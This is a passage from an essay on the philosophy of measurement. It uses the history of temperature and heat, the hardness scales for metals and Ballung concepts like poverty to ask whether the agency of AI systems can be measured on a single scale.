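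Temperature shows that a concept can start out rough and still end up with a single scale. Scientists began with a rough idea of temperature and made it precise. In *A Theory of Measurement*, Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) use this example only to make the limited point that a rough definition doesn't prove a concept will always be vague. To judge what is likely for agency, we also need to look at concepts whose refinement didn't end in a single scale.

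### Melting ice

Before Black, people commonly treated a thermometer's reading as a measure of how much heat a body contained. The Dutch scientist Pieter van Musschenbroek concluded that a cubic foot of gold, one of air and one of feathers in the same room contain the same quantity of heat, because a thermometer gives the same reading in each. Black objected that this confuses the quantity of heat with its intensity.

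In one of his arguments, Black reinterpreted an experiment in which Fahrenheit had mixed water with mercury. If we mix water at 100 degrees with an equal volume of water at 150, the result is 125. Black calculated that if the warmer liquid is mercury, the result is only 120. The mercury cools by 30 degrees while the water warms by 20, although the water gains exactly the heat that the mercury loses. A given amount of heat must therefore change the temperature of mercury one and a half times as much as that of an equal volume of water. (The modern figure is a little over twice.) The same ratio gives 130 degrees when the water is the warmer liquid, and 125 when there are three measures of mercury to two of water, whichever is warmer.

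Black's other argument came from melting ice. He put a lump of ice into an equal quantity of water at 176 °F, or 80 °C, and the mixture ended up no warmer than water about to freeze. If ice at its melting point needed only a little more heat to melt, as most people then believed, the mixture should have ended up at about 40 °C. Heat that could have warmed the same amount of water by 80 °C had melted the ice without making it any warmer. Black added that if the common opinion were true, whole snowfields would melt within minutes of reaching the melting point, and the floods would sweep everything away.

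Water can even get warmer as it freezes. Fahrenheit had found that still water may stay liquid several degrees below its freezing point. When someone shakes it, part of it suddenly turns to ice and the thermometer rises to the freezing point, although the surrounding air is colder and can't have supplied any heat.

The old concept of heat therefore split into two quantities, which can rank the same bodies in opposite orders. A red-hot nail has a higher temperature than a bucket of lukewarm water, but the bucket gives off far more heat as the two cool to the freezing point. Once we have both concepts, we don't need to decide which is "more heated".

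Temperature and heat both turned out to follow simple rules. Bodies in contact come to the same temperature, and one gains the heat that the other loses. People had started with one vague concept and split it into these two quantities, and the scale that Regnault and Kelvin improved measures only temperature. The sense of touch responds to both. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature because it draws heat from the hand faster. If agency follows the same path, it may first have to split, and then perhaps only one of the parts will get a scale like the thermometer's.

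### Two kinds of steel

Hardness also has numerical scales, but they never merged into one. In 1812 the mineralogist Friedrich Mohs ranked ten minerals, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, by which of them scratch which. Engineers usually measure a dent instead. In the Brinell test, they press a ball 10 mm wide into a metal and measure the width of the dent. In the Rockwell B test, they use a smaller ball and less force, and measure the depth. The Vickers test uses a diamond pyramid.

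No single table converts between the dent tests for all metals, so the standards organisation ASTM publishes separate tables for different metals. If the tests all measured one property, a single table could cover every metal. These figures come from ASTM's *Standard Hardness Conversion Tables for Metals* (2007). The first Brinell column is for carbon, alloy and tool steels, and the second is for plates of a common type of stainless steel.

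| Rockwell B | Brinell, ordinary steel | Brinell, stainless plate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 107 | 110 |
| 80 | 150 | 153 |
| 90 | 185 | 192 |
| 99 | 234 | 248 |
| 100 | 240 | 256 |

The two metals start 3 Brinell points apart and end 16 points apart. The order can change as well. An ordinary steel at 100 on the Rockwell scale is slightly harder by that test than a stainless plate at 99, but the steel converts to 240 on the Brinell scale and the plate to 248. The conversions are only approximate, so the exact difference doesn't mean much. ASTM explains the general pattern by calling this type of hardness "not a single fundamental property but a combination of properties". How much each property counts depends on the test. One is the metal's stiffness, which affects the conversions at both ends of the range.

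Low, Gettings and colleagues (1999), in *Rockwell Hardness*, go further and describe Rockwell hardness as dependent on the method. It doesn't exist apart from the test, so nobody can check a reading by measuring the same quantity another way. Laboratories instead compare their machines using reference blocks of metal. Defining hardness this way is close to defining temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer reads, but it is good enough for many purposes, and manufacturers regularly use the test to control production and to decide whether to accept a batch of metal.

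### Poverty lines and newborn babies

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and two co-authors distinguish precise concepts, such as age, from Ballung concepts, such as poverty, human welfare, disease and quality of life. A Ballung concept covers many features, often with no core that every instance shares, and which features matter depends on what people use the concept for. They took the word from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared such concepts to a congested urban area (*Ballungsgebiet* in German) with no clear edges.

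Suppose a country counts people as poor if their income is below 60% of the median. If the median is €20,000 a year, the poverty line is €12,000. If all incomes then double while prices stay the same, the line doubles too, and the same people count as poor. If the country had instead used a fixed line of €12,000, people who used to have between €6,000 and €12,000 would no longer count as poor. We can't find out which line is correct by collecting more accurate data on incomes. The relative line is more useful for finding out whose income is far below what is typical, and the fixed line for finding out who can afford food and rent. A government can choose either, or publish both.

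Bradburn and colleagues describe three ways to handle a Ballung concept. Researchers can pick out one precise feature and drop the rest, list the features in a table, or combine them into an index. A table usually gives only a partial ordering, as an agency profile does. Bradburn and colleagues think that if several European countries have mixed results on a list of health indicators, there is no fact about which country is healthiest.

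An index gives a complete ordering but can be misleading. One example is the Hamilton scale, a questionnaire that scores depression from 0 to 52. Suicidal behaviour can add up to 4 points, insomnia up to 6 and fidgeting up to 4. On these three items, someone who has attempted suicide could get the same score as someone who isn't suicidal but sleeps a little badly and fidgets. A sedative could then lower a patient's score without doing much for the depression.

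Bradburn and colleagues still think that some indexes are worth having. One of their examples is the Apgar score, which staff use to check quickly how a newborn baby is coping. It adds up five assessments, such as heart rate and breathing, to give a total from 0 to 10. But in their view, researchers who build an index for a Ballung concept create a new, more manageable concept and don't learn much about the old one. If the new concept turns out to appear in precise, predictive laws, researchers can start treating it as a precise concept.

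### When agreement is misleading

If agreement between measures points to a common cause, as the METR researcher suggests, then one way to tell a single quantity from a mixture may be to check whether measures with different designs agree over a wide range of situations.

Hardness shows why both conditions matter. In ASTM's tables for ordinary steels, the Vickers and Brinell numbers are identical from 100 to 240. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both tests divide the force by the area of the dent, and the designers of the Vickers test chose the angle of its pyramid to match Brinell's numbers. The agreement also fails outside that range, where a much harder steel has a Vickers number of 595 and a Brinell number of 560.

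Heat and temperature are a harder test for the proposal. As we warm a pan of water from freezing to boiling, the thermometer's reading rises almost exactly in proportion to the heat supplied. The two match much more closely than the readings of mercury and alcohol thermometers match each other. Someone who had studied only liquid water could reasonably conclude that heat and temperature are the same quantity, and would learn otherwise only by melting ice or boiling the water away.

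The two readings do have a common cause, the stove. So agreement can correctly indicate a common cause that isn't the quantity either instrument measures. Similarly, if developers train larger AI models on more data, the models might together get better at planning, handle more kinds of task and pursue goals more persistently. The common cause would be the amount of training, which wouldn't show that planning, generality and persistence are aspects of one quantity called agency. To find out, we would need an equivalent of melting ice, a case in which one of them changes a great deal while the others stay the same. Dung's navigation app, which can plan a long journey but can't travel, may be a simple example.

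The METR researcher also accepted that agreement between measures doesn't settle whether they track a single quantity without some idea of how common such unifying quantities are. If these quantities are rare, a few measures may still be more likely to agree by coincidence than because they track the same one.

### Why the cases turned out differently

Temperature ended up with one scale partly because the same conversion between two good thermometers works in every material. Experimenters studying heat found that they could change one quantity while holding the other fixed, and that each then followed its own simple rule. The properties that make up hardness can also be studied separately, and engineers measure stiffness by itself. They also keep the mixed hardness scales because a dent is easy to make and gives useful information. Poverty differs from these cases because people disagree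 partly about what the concept is for, which no experiment can settle.

These outcomes can also occur together. People can split a concept and still keep a mixed scale, and a government can set a conventional threshold on a quantity that has a good scale. Blood pressure has a standard unit, but in 2003 a US health institute lowered the upper limit for normal blood pressure to 120/80, while the American Heart Association had long used 140/90. Bradburn and colleagues point out that the number of people with normal blood pressure depends on which limit we use.

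Chang's account of epistemic iteration allows for all these outcomes, because he didn't claim that refinement must lead to one scale. Granados Mateo explains that, on this account, researchers justify their choice of starting standard afterwards, by finding that the corrections it made possible work. When Henry Cavendish planned an experiment to find the freezing point of mercury, he had to assume, without proof, that mercury contracts regularly all the way down to that point. Pouillet's instruments later agreed to within half a degree. If they had differed by 30 degrees, researchers following the same method would have had to give up either that assumption or the idea that all the instruments measured one thing.

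Even successful refinement can leave some choices open. Kelvin first proposed an absolute scale on which each degree yields the same amount of work from a given amount of heat. On that scale, the step from what we now call 200 kelvins to 400 would equal the step from 400 to 800. He later replaced it with the scale we use now. The two scales put all bodies in the same order, and the same formula always converts between them, so they measure the same property. The choice between them depends mostly on which gives simpler laws, and it matters much less than the choice between Brinell and Rockwell or between two poverty lines.

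### What each outcome would look like for agency

If agency has one scale, measures of different design should agree more closely as researchers improve them, first for one kind of system and then across different kinds. The eight language models that Everitt and colleagues tested came in roughly the same order on four tasks, which is a small step in this direction. But MEG and empowerment rank even two simple robots in opposite orders. A defender of the single scale could reply that empowerment doesn't measure agency and should be dropped. That may well be right, but we can't drop it because it disagrees with MEG. If we keep only the measures that agree with each other, their agreement is no longer evidence for a single scale. Regnault avoided this problem because he rejected mercury thermometers for disagreeing with each other, not for disagreeing with air thermometers.

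The online contributor who compared agency with heat expects agency to split into several factors, and thinks many borderline cases are systems in which one factor is weak or missing. A thermostat compares a reading with a target but doesn't plan or learn. Another contributor replied by suggesting a list of possible components, such as sensing, modelling, planning and acting, with many examples rated on each. This could separate the factors, but a split like Black's would also require each factor to obey rules that make it worth measuring alone. Options and goal-directedness partly meet this requirement, since a slippery floor changes a mouse's options but not its goal-directedness, much as melting changes the heat in ice but not its temperature. Researchers have not yet found a rule for either that is as simple or as general as the rule that one body gains the heat another loses.

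If Dung is right, the lasting result will be a profile, and some pairs of systems will remain impossible to rank however well we measure each dimension. A profile is easy to misread, though. Bradburn and colleagues point out that a table of results may list several imperfect estimates of one true value, or it may describe something that has no single value. We should keep trying to bring the numbers together only in the first case. Dung clearly intends the second, but a profile of agency would look the same in both cases, so it isn't evidence that agency has no single value.

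If Abel and colleagues are right that agency depends on a reference frame, measures of agency may end up like the hardness scales. Conversions might work for similar systems under similar conditions but fail between a bacterium and a chess program. Researchers would then have to report the frame along with the score. ASTM similarly requires anyone who converts a hardness reading to give the original number and its scale, as in "353 HBW (38 HRC)", a Brinell value converted from a Rockwell one. The equivalent for the mouse would be "0.69 nats, for the goal of getting cheese, with moves recorded as toward or away".

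Hardness seems to fit the evidence best so far. Everitt and colleagues found a fairly stable order within one class of systems, while the two records of the mouse's moves have no common conversion. But this evidence is thin, since it comes from a few language models stacking blocks and from examples invented to make a point. It is also compatible with a later split, because we would expect a mixed scale if researchers were measuring several quantities they hadn't yet separated.

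A regulator may have to define agency before this refinement is finished. A law that applies only to highly agentic AI systems needs a definition that a court can use, and the regulator could write one by choosing some dimensions of agency, weighting them and setting a threshold. Like a poverty line, such a definition could be reasonable for its purpose without being the only correct one.
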